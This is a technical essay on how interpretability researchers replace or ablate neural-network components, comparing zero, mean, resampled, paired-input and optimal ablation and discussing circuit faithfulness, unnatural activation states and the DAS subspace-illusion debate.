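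Let g(a) be the average loss with the component held at a, and let a* be the value that minimizes g. No other input-independent replacement does less damage than holding the component at a*. Zero ablation gives a loss of g(0) and mean ablation gives g at the mean, and neither can be lower than g(a*). Resampling draws a at random without regard to the current input, so its loss is the average of g over the draws, which can't be lower than g(a*) either.

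For the unit that outputs (a − b)², where the normal pairs are (4, 4) and (6, 6), replacing a with a constant c gives an average loss of (c − 5)² + 1, measured as the change in output. The loss is 26 with zero, 2 with resampling, and 1 with the best constant, 5. Conditional replacement gives no loss, but it doesn't contradict the proof because its values depend on b, and so on the input. The example also shows that optimal ablation can leave some spoofing, as Li and Janson acknowledge. Here b already carries all the information in a, so removing a arguably deletes nothing, and the remaining loss of 1 comes from the mismatch between the constant and b.

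### Six replacements on one task

Li and Janson used six methods to ablate the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. The second column of the table gives optimal ablation's loss as a share of each method's loss, for the median component. The third shows how closely each method's ranking of the components agrees with the ranking from paired inputs, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

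| Replacement | Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss | Rank correlation with paired inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean over the task's prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Random resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over the paired prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Paired input | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as the optimal constant. Both replacements delete all of the component's information about the prompt, so deletion can't explain the difference, and Li and Janson attribute all of it to spoofing. By their account, spoofing accounts for nearly nine tenths of the importance that zero ablation assigns to a typical component. But they use the term broadly. If later components rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, zeroing the head harms them without giving them false information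 about the prompt, and that harm still counts as spoofing.

A researcher who only wants to know which heads to study needs the rankings more than the sizes. Optimal ablation's rankings agreed best with the standard, and zero ablation's agreed worst. The standard is itself an ablation method. Li and Janson trust it because two prompts that share most of their words supply replacement values that fit together. The agreement is some evidence that optimal ablation also avoids spoofing, at least on a task where good pairs exist. Optimal ablation also has the advantage of not needing pairs.

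They describe optimal ablation as, in a certain sense, the canonical way to measure a component's importance. The proof supports this when the question is how well the model could do without A, but other questions call for other replacement values. An engineer who wants to know what happens when a component fails needs to use the value that the failure would produce. Someone who asks whether a component could ever change the answer needs to try its other values, because optimal ablation can miss a unit like the earlier one, which matters only when its value is 9.

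The constant also depends on the task. The correct answer to every prompt in the indirect object task is a name, so a constant fitted to those prompts can itself make the model more likely to predict a name. A head that only signals that a name comes next would therefore look useless under optimal ablation, even though the model depends on that signal.

In a separate experiment, Li and Janson compared trained constants with added noise as ways to locate the components that recall facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger model. The procedure hides the subject of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", restores the original output of a few layers, and measures how much of the right answer's lost probability returns. The right answer's probability averaged 30.6 percent on normal prompts, 12.3 percent with noise and 8.7 percent with constants, which fits the view that noise leaves a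 trace of the original. At the last word of the prompt, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6 percent of the loss under constants, while the best group under noise recovered 20.2 percent. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7 percent under constants and 7.0 percent under noise. Constants thus show a clearer difference between layers, but nobody knows independently where the model recalls these facts, so the experiment can't show that constants locate them more accurately.

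### Circuit scores that change with the ablation

A circuit is *faithful* if it does what researchers claim it does. To test this, they usually ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the model's performance remains. Because this replaces hundreds of values at once, the choice of replacement matters more than it does when ablating a single head.

Li and Janson searched for the best circuits under four kinds of ablation, treating a circuit as a set of *edges*, the connections from one component to a later one. On the indirect object task, with 1,000 edges, the best circuit under optimal ablation had 32 percent less loss than the best with paired inputs, 62 percent less than with mean ablation and 88 percent less than with resampling. Small circuits therefore explain much more of the model's behaviour when the rest of the model is held at well-chosen constants.

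Part of this gain may come from the constants themselves, which the search trains together with the circuit. Each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLPs has a constant of 768 numbers, for a total of about 120,000 adjustable numbers. The constants are the same for every prompt, so they can't indicate which name is right, but they can make the model more likely to produce a name.

A comparison with hand-traced circuits counts in favour of optimal ablation. Under mean, resample and paired-input ablation, automated searches found circuits for indirect object identification with fewer edges than the hand-traced circuit and 84 to 85 percent less loss. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29 percent less loss than the hand-traced one. If the hand-traced circuit contains most of the heads that matter, as the detailed work behind it suggests, the other methods made it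 look much worse than it was.

In 2024, Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders retested three published circuits and found that the scores depended heavily on how they ran the test. Wang and colleagues had reported that their indirect object circuit accounted for 87 percent of the model's logit difference when they ablated whole heads outside the circuit. This method left in place every connection between the heads inside the circuit, including connections missing from their diagram. When Miller and his colleagues also ablated those missing connections, at the word positions the diagram specified, the average score rose to nearly 150 percent, meaning that the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Some individual prompts scored above 10,000 percent.

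The circuit's score also rose as the researchers computed the mean over more prompts, and about four prompts were enough to reproduce the 87 percent. They suspect that a mean over a few prompts still points towards particular wrong names, and that this effect disappears with many prompts. In Li and Janson's terms, averaging over more prompts reduces spoofing.

The largest change came from a circuit in Pythia 2.8B that recalls which of three sports a famous athlete plays. It did well when the researchers replaced the edges outside it with means, but its accuracy fell to zero when they resampled them. Mean ablation removes information about the sport, so the model is right by chance about a third of the time. A resampled activation comes from another athlete and can push the model towards that athlete's sport. The original work aimed to find where the model retrieves the sport and did not claim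 a complete circuit, so the fall to zero does not refute it. Ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance under both methods.

### Whether the ablation defines the task

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders concluded that a set of prompts has no single correct circuit, because the ablation is part of the definition of the task. With zero ablation, the circuit must include everything the model needs to complete the sentence about Mary and John, including whatever leads it to produce a name at all. Mean ablation over similar prompts preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to include the parts that pick the right one.

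Miller and his colleagues' best evidence comes from models built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into the weights of a small transformer, so researchers know exactly what every part does. In an earlier test, three search algorithms had scored fairly poorly. That test defined the correct circuits by zero ablation but ran the searches with resampling. Information that is the same for every input survives resampling but not zeroing, so the "correct" circuits contained edges whose removal by resampling had no effect. Two of the algorithms had also searched for components, although the correct circuits were defined as lists of edges. When Miller and his colleagues used resampling and edges throughout, all three algorithms found the correct circuits perfectly.

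A reader objected that any clear enough question has a correct ablation. Zero ablation, for instance, answers the question of how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch. The researchers replied that they had meant the same thing. They disagreed more with the reader's suggestion that mean ablation is only a substitute for resampling that takes less compute, because a single resampled activation biases the model towards one particular wrong output. The reader had in mind averaging over many resampled runs, which is different from running the model once with an averaged activation. For the unit that outputs (a − b)², the first method gives 2 and the second gives 1.

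The reader also pointed out that "mean ablation" is undefined until someone specifies the reference set. Using a mean over ordinary web text would remove the expectation of a name about as well as zero ablation does. The researchers agreed, which weakens their rule that zero ablation suits one question and mean ablation the other. The choice of reference set can affect what a circuit has to explain as much as the choice between zero and mean ablation.

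### The case for resampling

Lawrence Chan and colleagues made the main argument for resampling in 2022, when they proposed *causal scrubbing*, a strict test of explanations. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) summarises its two requirements. First, any two values with the same meaning must be interchangeable. If someone claims that a neuron is above some threshold exactly when a variable contains a string, then swapping any ordinary value above the threshold for another should not affect performance. Second, the value of a part treated as irrelevant in the explanation must be replaceable by any value that part took during training.

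Mean ablation checks the second requirement at only one value, the mean. Suppose a unit matters only when its value is 9, and an explanation treats it as irrelevant. The explanation would pass this check, but repeated resampling would eventually draw a 9 and expose the mistake.

Chan and colleagues had three objections to replacing a component's output with its mean. Doing so can put the model in states unlike any it normally reaches, it can change the measured performance unpredictably, and it removes variation that the model may depend on. The last objection applies when the model needs the output to vary but doesn't need it to track the input correctly, because the mean then does damage that a random draw would not.

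### The dispute over weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used mean ablation despite these objections, in models they designed to be easy to interpret. During training they forced most of the weights to zero, leaving about 1 in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of nodes (single neurons and channels) that still performed well when every other node was frozen at its mean over the training data. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of equal general ability. The quotation mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

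The team concedes that their circuits don't fully meet the standards of causal scrubbing, and that tests that resampled the irrelevant nodes were much harder to pass than tests that mean-ablated them. They argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because unusual activations matter only if the circuit depends on the frozen nodes, and in that case they should hurt performance far more often than they help. To guard against the loss of useful variation, the team also ablated the circuits themselves, and performance collapsed.

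Gao and colleagues also rejected paired inputs after early experiments in which they made good scores easier to reach but produced less satisfying circuits. In one task, the model must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so paired-input ablation keeps the name intact everywhere, and the search can omit the part of the model that copies it. Mean ablation removes the name, so the search has to include that part.

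The defence assumes that freezing nodes is more likely to hurt than help. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, tested this kind of search on small models trained on children's stories and found reasons to doubt that assumption. In one task, the model had to continue "when leo went to the woods," with the word "is", and the same sentence about Rita with the word "when". No model trained on stories would have a mechanism for this nonsense task, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. An ordinary task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

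Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The two people in the search data always differed in gender, so a circuit could predict the pronoun either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model was right in 81 percent of sentences where both people had the same gender, so it must mostly use the first name. Drori ran the search 100 times and kept the 77 runs that reached the target loss. Many of these runs found a circuit that used the second name and almost always failed when the genders matched.

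In a comment below the post, a researcher who had met the same problem in related work explains how this can happen. A search that is allowed to silence very many nodes can choose them so that their effects cancel and leave whatever output it is optimizing for. If a model had 1,000 nodes, there would be about 2 × 10⁵⁷ ways to keep 30 of them. The frozen nodes needn't help on average, because the search only has to find one combination in which they do.

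The commenter's remedy is to let an adversary choose which discarded nodes to ablate, and to require the circuit to work whatever the adversary chooses. This resembles Beckers's idea that a sufficient cause guarantees the outcome whatever happens to the variables outside it. An adversary without limits could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise on a particular input, so the commenter's group makes it choose one set of nodes for a whole batch of inputs.

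Drori's evidence is stronger against the search than against the mean. He replaced discarded nodes with zeros because this usually gave smaller circuits. He later wrote that using the mean might have been more faithful, though the circuit for choosing a pronoun would have needed about 100 more nodes. A reply, apparently from the OpenAI team, reported that using the mean generally gave them smaller circuits. A step that rescales the residual stream before the model's output also contributed to the problem. With most nodes set to zero, the stream is weaker, so this step amplifies what remains. When he held the scale at its value from the original run, the circuits became much larger.

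One piece of evidence from Gao and colleagues doesn't depend on any replacement value. Their circuit for closing nested lists tracks bracket depth by averaging over all the preceding text, so they predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close it wrongly. The complete model, with nothing ablated, made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers probably wouldn't have been able to predict the mistake from a circuit that a search had assembled from unrelated parts. However, they traced only three circuits by hand, so this evidence doesn't cover the rest.

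### When zero is an ordinary value

Setting a component to zero is easier to justify for a sparse autoencoder feature than for an attention head. A head's output is rarely zero, whereas a feature that responds to commas in lists of numbers is zero on almost all text, and its zero value means that no such comma is present. Setting that feature to zero therefore comes close to removing the concept, although a zero may still be unusual in combination with the other active features.

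A feature's mean depends greatly on the reference set. If a feature is active on one word in a thousand, with a value of 10, its mean over ordinary text is 0.01, so mean and zero ablation are almost the same. But a feature for Python code is active on every prompt in a Python task. Its mean over those prompts is close to its usual value, so mean ablation leaves it on. Zero ablation turns it off, and a circuit must then include it to work.

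Some researchers who build circuits from these features choose the mean for this reason. The resulting circuit leaves out everything that is constant across the task, which makes it smaller and easier to read. But it therefore can't explain how the model recognised Python.

Nodes in weight-sparse models fall between these two cases, since Gao and colleagues allow about one activation in four to be nonzero. Zero is a common value for many nodes, but others are active nearly all the time. Drori's circuits left out some nodes whose removal did a lot of damage, and he found that many of these were nearly always active. He suspects that they act like a constant offset that keeps later activations in their normal range. For such a node, the mean is a much better stand-in for absence than zero.

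### Scores below chance

In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) replaces the values of removed edges with values from paired inputs rather than zeros, because zeros could make an edge look important merely by putting the network in an unfamiliar state. He also changes the model by removing the weakest edges, training a small add-on to restore the original model's predictions through the remaining edges, and repeating the process. Across four tasks and eight language models, this gave smaller circuits than the strongest standard search in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of about 8 on average. For the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the circuit kept 58 of the model's 2,041 edges.

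He then removed each circuit, leaving the rest of the model running, and compared the result with removing an equal number of random edges. The table gives median accuracy:

| Task | Nothing removed | Circuit removed | Random edges removed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Copying a repeated pattern | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
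| Completing code documentation | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.25 |

The comparison with random edges shows that the circuits produce most of the behaviour. But three of the scores in the third column are well below chance, and a model that had only lost the relevant information would not do worse than guessing. The scores depend on how the prompts are paired. In the agreement task, the paired prompt turns a singular subject into a plural one, or the reverse, so each replaced edge now carries evidence for the wrong verb. In the indirect object task, the paired prompt contains three different names and implies no answer, so accuracy falls only to chance. A score of 0.00 therefore reflects both the deletion of information and very effective spoofing.

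Senthil Kumar notes that his edge counts depend on this choice of ablation, so they are not directly comparable with counts from mean or zero ablation. The circuits describe the retrained model, which gives the same answer as the original on about 96.5 percent of test prompts, so they are a good but indirect guide to the original.

### Removing an effect and reproducing it

Two ablations of the same heads can also serve as separate tests. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M prompts of 200 symbols, each either B or C. They measured how the model's preference between two answer words shifted when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150, then looked for the heads that caused the shift. Setting those heads to zero should make the shift disappear, while replacing their outputs with averages from prompts with the other number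 of Bs should reproduce it.

When the order of the symbols was random, about seven heads passed both tests. Zeroing them removed 87 percent of the shift, and substituting their averages from the other count reproduced it with a score of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. When the same number of heads was chosen by the zeroing test alone, zeroing them removed 90 percent of the shift, but substitution reproduced it with a score of only 0.72. The heads whose zeroing removes the most of the shift are therefore not always the ones that best carry the information. When all the Cs came first, zeroing even 12 heads removed only 66 percent of the shift.

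Li and colleagues also tested the heads on a task in ordinary English, where the model reads sixteen reports and judges which of two states is supported by more of them. Zeroing eight heads, which had been chosen using only prompts with symbols, lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Zeroing random sets of eight heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points.

### Matched controls

Without the random sets, a fall of 8.2 points would be hard to interpret, since removing any eight heads might do some harm. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, shows how much such comparisons can change a conclusion. She zeroed each head of GPT-2 small on a task that requires copying a word from a repeated sequence, picked the five heads with the largest effects, and tested them on new examples. Removing one of these heads lowered the log probability of the right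 word by an average of 0.412. The average drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of five heads had as large an effect as the chosen five.

The effect was real but not clearly specific to copying, because removing the same heads also harmed the model's predictions on arithmetic. The extra harm to copying was larger than for most random sets in the first run (p = 0.078), but a planned repeat with more examples gave weaker evidence (p = 0.274). On a smaller model, DistilGPT2, the chosen heads passed this test. Huang used only zero ablation and acknowledges that part of the effect could come from the unusual zeros.

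She also found an error in existing code, unrelated to the replacement value. The code zeroed a slice of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed its heads together, so it removed part of every head instead of one whole head. The measured effects had almost no correlation with the correct ones (0.057), and the two top-five lists had no heads in common.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applies a similar comparison to whole circuits, across six tasks and five language models. On most tasks, zeroing a circuit of heads and MLPs did more harm than zeroing a random set with as many of each. But zeroing the circuit for a different task did nearly as much harm, probably because circuits for different tasks share many of the same MLPs. With one method of finding circuits, zeroing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing other tasks' circuits,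 and with another method the difference was 5.4 points. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, although they varied far more from prompt to prompt. The conclusions also held with mean ablation, so the choice of comparison mattered more here than the choice between zero and mean ablation.

Removing a random set of heads may disturb the network less than removing the chosen set only because the random heads have smaller outputs. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* describes a control for this. Replacing a layer's output with its mean adds a vector to the residual stream, equal to the mean minus the actual output. The control shuffles the entries of this vector before adding it, so the disturbance has the same size and enters at the same place but is unrelated to what the layer computed.

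In the smallest MambaVision model, an image classifier, ablating one layer's output lowered accuracy by an average of 0.34 percentage points, and the shuffled numbers lowered it by almost exactly as much. The average difference was probably between −0.044 and +0.016 points. The same control did find differences in two other image classifiers, where ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled numbers did in DeiT-Small and up to 1.0 point more in Swin-T. Removing a single layer from MambaVision lowers accuracy so little that there is not much to explain. Still, ranking its layers by ablation alone would mostly measure how sensitive the network is to a disturbance at each position.

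## Tests of whether removal puts the network in unnatural states

Comparing the removal of a component with an arbitrary change of the same size shows whether removal does more, but not whether the network could reach the resulting state on a real input. Researchers have tested this by comparing altered activations with natural ones and by building small networks whose workings they already know.

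### Swapping part of a natural state

Values copied from real runs can still form combinations that no input produces, as with the unit that outputs (a − b)². Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that swapping individual numbers between natural states almost always risks creating such combinations.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and natural activations fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. The states c + (r, 0) and c + (0, r) lie on the edge of the disc, so both are natural. If we combine the first number of the first state with the second number of the second, we get c + (r, r). Its distance from the centre is √(r² + r²) = r√2, about 41 percent farther out than the farthest natural state.

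Most swaps are less extreme. If natural activations filled the disc evenly, about 9.5 percent of random swaps would land outside it. Swaps always stay within the natural states only if those states include every combination of the values that each number can take. A solid shape without dents meets this condition only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

Replacing a whole layer's activations at every token position with those from another input always gives a natural state, but it amounts to running the network on that other input from that layer onward.

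### How far real interventions stray

Grant and colleagues measured this *divergence* from natural activations for three methods in language models. One of them, mean-difference patching, adds the average difference between two classes of input to an activation. Another uses a sparse autoencoder to replace an activation with a version rebuilt from its features, usually with some error.

The third method, distributed alignment search (DAS), comes from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). It is an interchange intervention that converts the activation to new coordinates and learns which ones to replace so that the network behaves as a proposed algorithm predicts. Grant and colleagues tested a version from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) that also learns how many coordinates to replace.

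Grant and colleagues compared sets of activations by *earth mover's distance*, roughly the least movement needed to turn one set into the other. For all three methods, the altered activations were farther from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. They stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid or their conclusions wrong.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) used a control position to check whether activations drifting from their normal values could explain a result. Interventions at one position in the text strongly changed the confidence that the model Gemma 3 expressed, while interventions at the next position had a very different effect. The activations drifted by similar amounts at both positions, so general disruption can't explain the difference. However, the interventions could still have triggered an unusual pathway that starts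 only at the first position.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call divergence *harmless* if it makes no difference to later layers. If the next layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, adding any v with Wv = 0 doesn't change the result, because W(h + v) = Wh. For example, if the next layer uses only the sum of two activations, raising one by 3 and lowering the other by 3 has no effect, even if the resulting pair of values never occurs naturally.

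Divergence is *pernicious* if it produces its effect through a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is silent on natural inputs. In their example, four numbers feed three units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs "A" if its units sum to more than 0, and "B" otherwise. Each class has two kinds of natural input. To turn a B state into an A state, mean-difference patching adds the average A state minus the average B state, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

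| State | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second natural A | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| First natural B | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Second natural B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after patching | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B after patching | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

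Both patches succeed, but the first works only through unit 3, which is 0 on every natural input. A researcher who saw only the answers would wrongly conclude that the first patch had used the network's normal route to "A", even if the intervention met all of Woodward's conditions.

To confirm the diagnosis, Grant and colleagues move the patched state to the nearest point between the two natural A states, where the network no longer answers "A". This check isn't decisive, because that point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is the average of the two A states, and the network doesn't answer "A" there even though it does for both states. The check also cancels the effect of the second patch, although that patch used only unit 1, as some natural A inputs do. Looking at which units switch on, another safeguard they suggest, correctly distinguishes the two patches.

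A hidden pathway can also have no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, "C", and a signal from the context. After the first patch, the network still answers "A" when this signal is weak. When the signal is 0.8, it answers "C", which it wouldn't do for any natural input with the same signal. Because nobody can test every context, Grant and colleagues recommend repeating interventions in several contexts and reporting any divergence that later layers could respond to.

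Whether a divergence matters also depends on the claim being made. A change that cancels out in the next layer doesn't affect a claim about that layer's output, but it may invalidate a claim about the individual connections whose contributions cancel.

### Keeping altered states closer to natural ones

Grant and colleagues also tried training DAS to diverge less. For each patched state, they averaged natural activations that had the properties the patch was meant to produce, then penalised the patched state's distance from that average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy.

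The next experiment used an artificial task with ten classes, in which each activation had two informative numbers and 16 that were pure noise. Training on the penalty alone, applied only to the coordinates being swapped, cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy was above 99 percent with either kind of training.

The penalty also helped when they trained on one group of classes and tested on another with different spacing. Across 30 training runs, divergence accounted for 73 percent of the variation in accuracy on the new classes. But the runs used only three training methods and two groups of classes, so this correlation may mostly reflect differences between the methods.

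The penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller divergence may still activate a hidden pathway. Using an average as the target is also risky because, in their example, the network doesn't treat the average A state as an A.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moves activations along the curved region that natural activations occupy. This kept the model's outputs close to natural outputs, while moving activations in a straight line produced outputs far from natural ones.

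### The subspace illusion

DAS can also find a direction that controls the output even though the network never uses it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an *interpretability illusion* and demonstrates it with a network that copies its input. On input x, the three hidden values are h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃.

The value h₁ varies with the input, but it is *disconnected* because no later part of the network uses it. The value h₂ is *dormant*, meaning that it could change the output but is always 0. Only h₃ carries the input to the output. Replacing either h₁ or h₂ alone with its value from another input has no effect.

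Now suppose the input is 1 and we replace the *sum* h₁ + h₂ with its value on input 5, leaving the difference h₁ − h₂ and h₃ unchanged. The sum becomes 5 and the difference stays at 1, so h₁ is 3 and h₂ is 2. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had changed the input to 5. The replacement used information from the disconnected value, h₁, to change the dormant value, h₂, which then changed the output. A researcher could easily conclude that the network stores its input in h₁ + h₂.

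Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They used DAS to find a direction that encodes whether the repeated name came first or second, once in an MLP that contributes little to the task and once in the residual stream. They then removed the part of the MLP direction that the MLP's output weights cancel, and the part of the residual stream direction that the name mover heads don't use when choosing where to attend.

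| What they replaced | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, same direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, same direction without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

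In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself. Replacing the whole MLP activation even helps the model slightly. In the residual stream, all three replacements work. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. This is strong evidence that such directions needn't reflect anything the MLP has learned.

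They acknowledge that the MLP might instead contain two real signals that normally cancel each other out. They consider this unlikely because, they argue, almost any MLP between two components that communicate would then contain such a pair. They recommend searching in the residual stream and confirming results with other kinds of evidence.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations usually vary partly in directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation can lie partly in those directions.

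Everyone accepts the direction h₃ in the copying network as genuine, but part of it has no effect on the output. When this part is removed and the swap from input 1 to input 5 is repeated, the output reaches only 1.8, so h₃ fails the test for being genuine.

The figure of 1.8 comes from leaving the remaining direction at its shortened length. Patching along a direction normally means first restoring it to length 1. The output is then 5, so h₃ passes. But the illusory direction h₁ + h₂ also gives 5 when treated this way, so the test can't separate the genuine direction from the illusory one in this network. This supports the reply's conclusion but not its arithmetic. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where an MLP's output has 768 dimensions instead of one, so a direction doesn't pass automatically.

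Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2 because the MLP direction changed only 4.2 percent of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. The logit difference can fall by a large fraction without changing the answer. For example, if the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025 against one alternative, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues argue that a 47 percent fall still matters, because several components often perform the same task and three such effects together would change the answer.

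The reply is most convincing about a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction trained that way may learn only to produce one particular answer.

The two groups largely agree about where GPT-2 small represents the order of the names. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, accuracy was about 70 percent in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP. The two groups disagree about what a clear case of a dormant pathway would mean if someone found one. Wu and colleagues would count it as a discovery about the network's hidden causal structure.

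### When a part does more than the whole

In the residual stream, replacing only the direction found by DAS had a larger effect than replacing the whole activation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that this is common and explains why. If we split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of replacing each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of replacing the whole. So one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together push the output in the opposite direction.

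The copying network illustrates this. When the input changes from 1 to 5, replacing h₁ + h₂ raises the output by 4, replacing h₁ − h₂ lowers it by 4, and replacing h₃ raises it by 4. Replacing all of them at once also raises it by 4.

DAS usually trains on an objective that keeps rewarding larger effects, so it favours parts of the activation whose effects the rest counteracts. On film reviews in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, changing a single direction in the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as changing the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the objective, making its target the effect of changing the whole input. Across fourteen models, this brought the learned direction's effect close to that target.

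A larger effect is therefore not better evidence that a direction carries a concept. Comparing the effect with that of the whole activation is an easy way to detect exaggeration, but it would not reveal the illusion in the copying network, where h₁ + h₂ has exactly the same effect as the whole activation.

### Hidden pathways planted on purpose

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which successful interventions rely on a hidden pathway. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) therefore planted such pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt, and the researchers can switch them off to see whether an intervention depended on them. They ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing "he" or "she" and making a verb agree with its subject.

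Distance from natural activations at the place of the intervention was a poor guide to whether an intervention succeeded through a genuine pathway or a planted one. Each measure's score was how often it ranked a success through a planted pathway as more suspicious than a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46, meaning that the misleading interventions tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones.

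This casts doubt on automatic warnings based on distance. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score language models' answers during training, flags a patched activation if it is far from its usual distribution, and labels the divergence pernicious if the patch also has a sizeable effect on the output. The distance it uses scored 0.82 in one of Liu and Chen's comparisons and 0.32 in another. A successful test of a genuine feature also has a sizeable effect, so the rule would wrongly label such a test pernicious whenever the patched activation was far from its usual distribution.

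Liu and Chen's own detector reruns the network while keeping each unit downstream of the removal within the range it shows on natural inputs with the same answer, and measures how much of the effect disappears. It scored 0.82 or more when the planted pathway pushed individual units outside their range. When each unit stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Adding a check on combinations helped in most cases.

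They also trained DAS on the altered models. On the pronoun task, between 81 and 100 percent of its successes relied mainly on the easily visible kinds of planted pathways. In GPT-2 small, penalising unusual activity in later layers cut that share from nearly all to under 5 percent. Because the researchers had made these pathways strong and easy to trigger, the result shows that DAS exploits shortcuts when they exist, but not how common they are.

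In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent of successful DAS interventions on verb agreement depended on such units when DAS was barred from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The first result suggests that ordinary patching in the older models rarely relies on abnormal unit values, but neither figure counts pathways that rely only on unusual combinations of normal values.

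### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS normally uses a linear change of coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without this restriction, researchers can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
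- Some activation in each layer can produce every possible output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's steps, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

If every input produces a distinct activation, a flexible enough map can identify which inputs the swapped values came from. It can then output an activation that produces whatever output the algorithm predicts, so the map computes the result and the network only passes it on.

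In practice, nonlinear maps can succeed even if the network can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models whose weights were still random on the indirect object task. Their nonlinear maps reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy for an algorithm that tracks the order of the names. The accuracy of linear maps followed the largest model's own performance much more closely as training progressed.

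Taking replacement values from real runs doesn't prevent unnatural states, which occurred in these experiments even though all the swapped values came from real inputs. The swap happens in the map's coordinates, and converting back to the network's own coordinates can produce an activation unlike any natural one.

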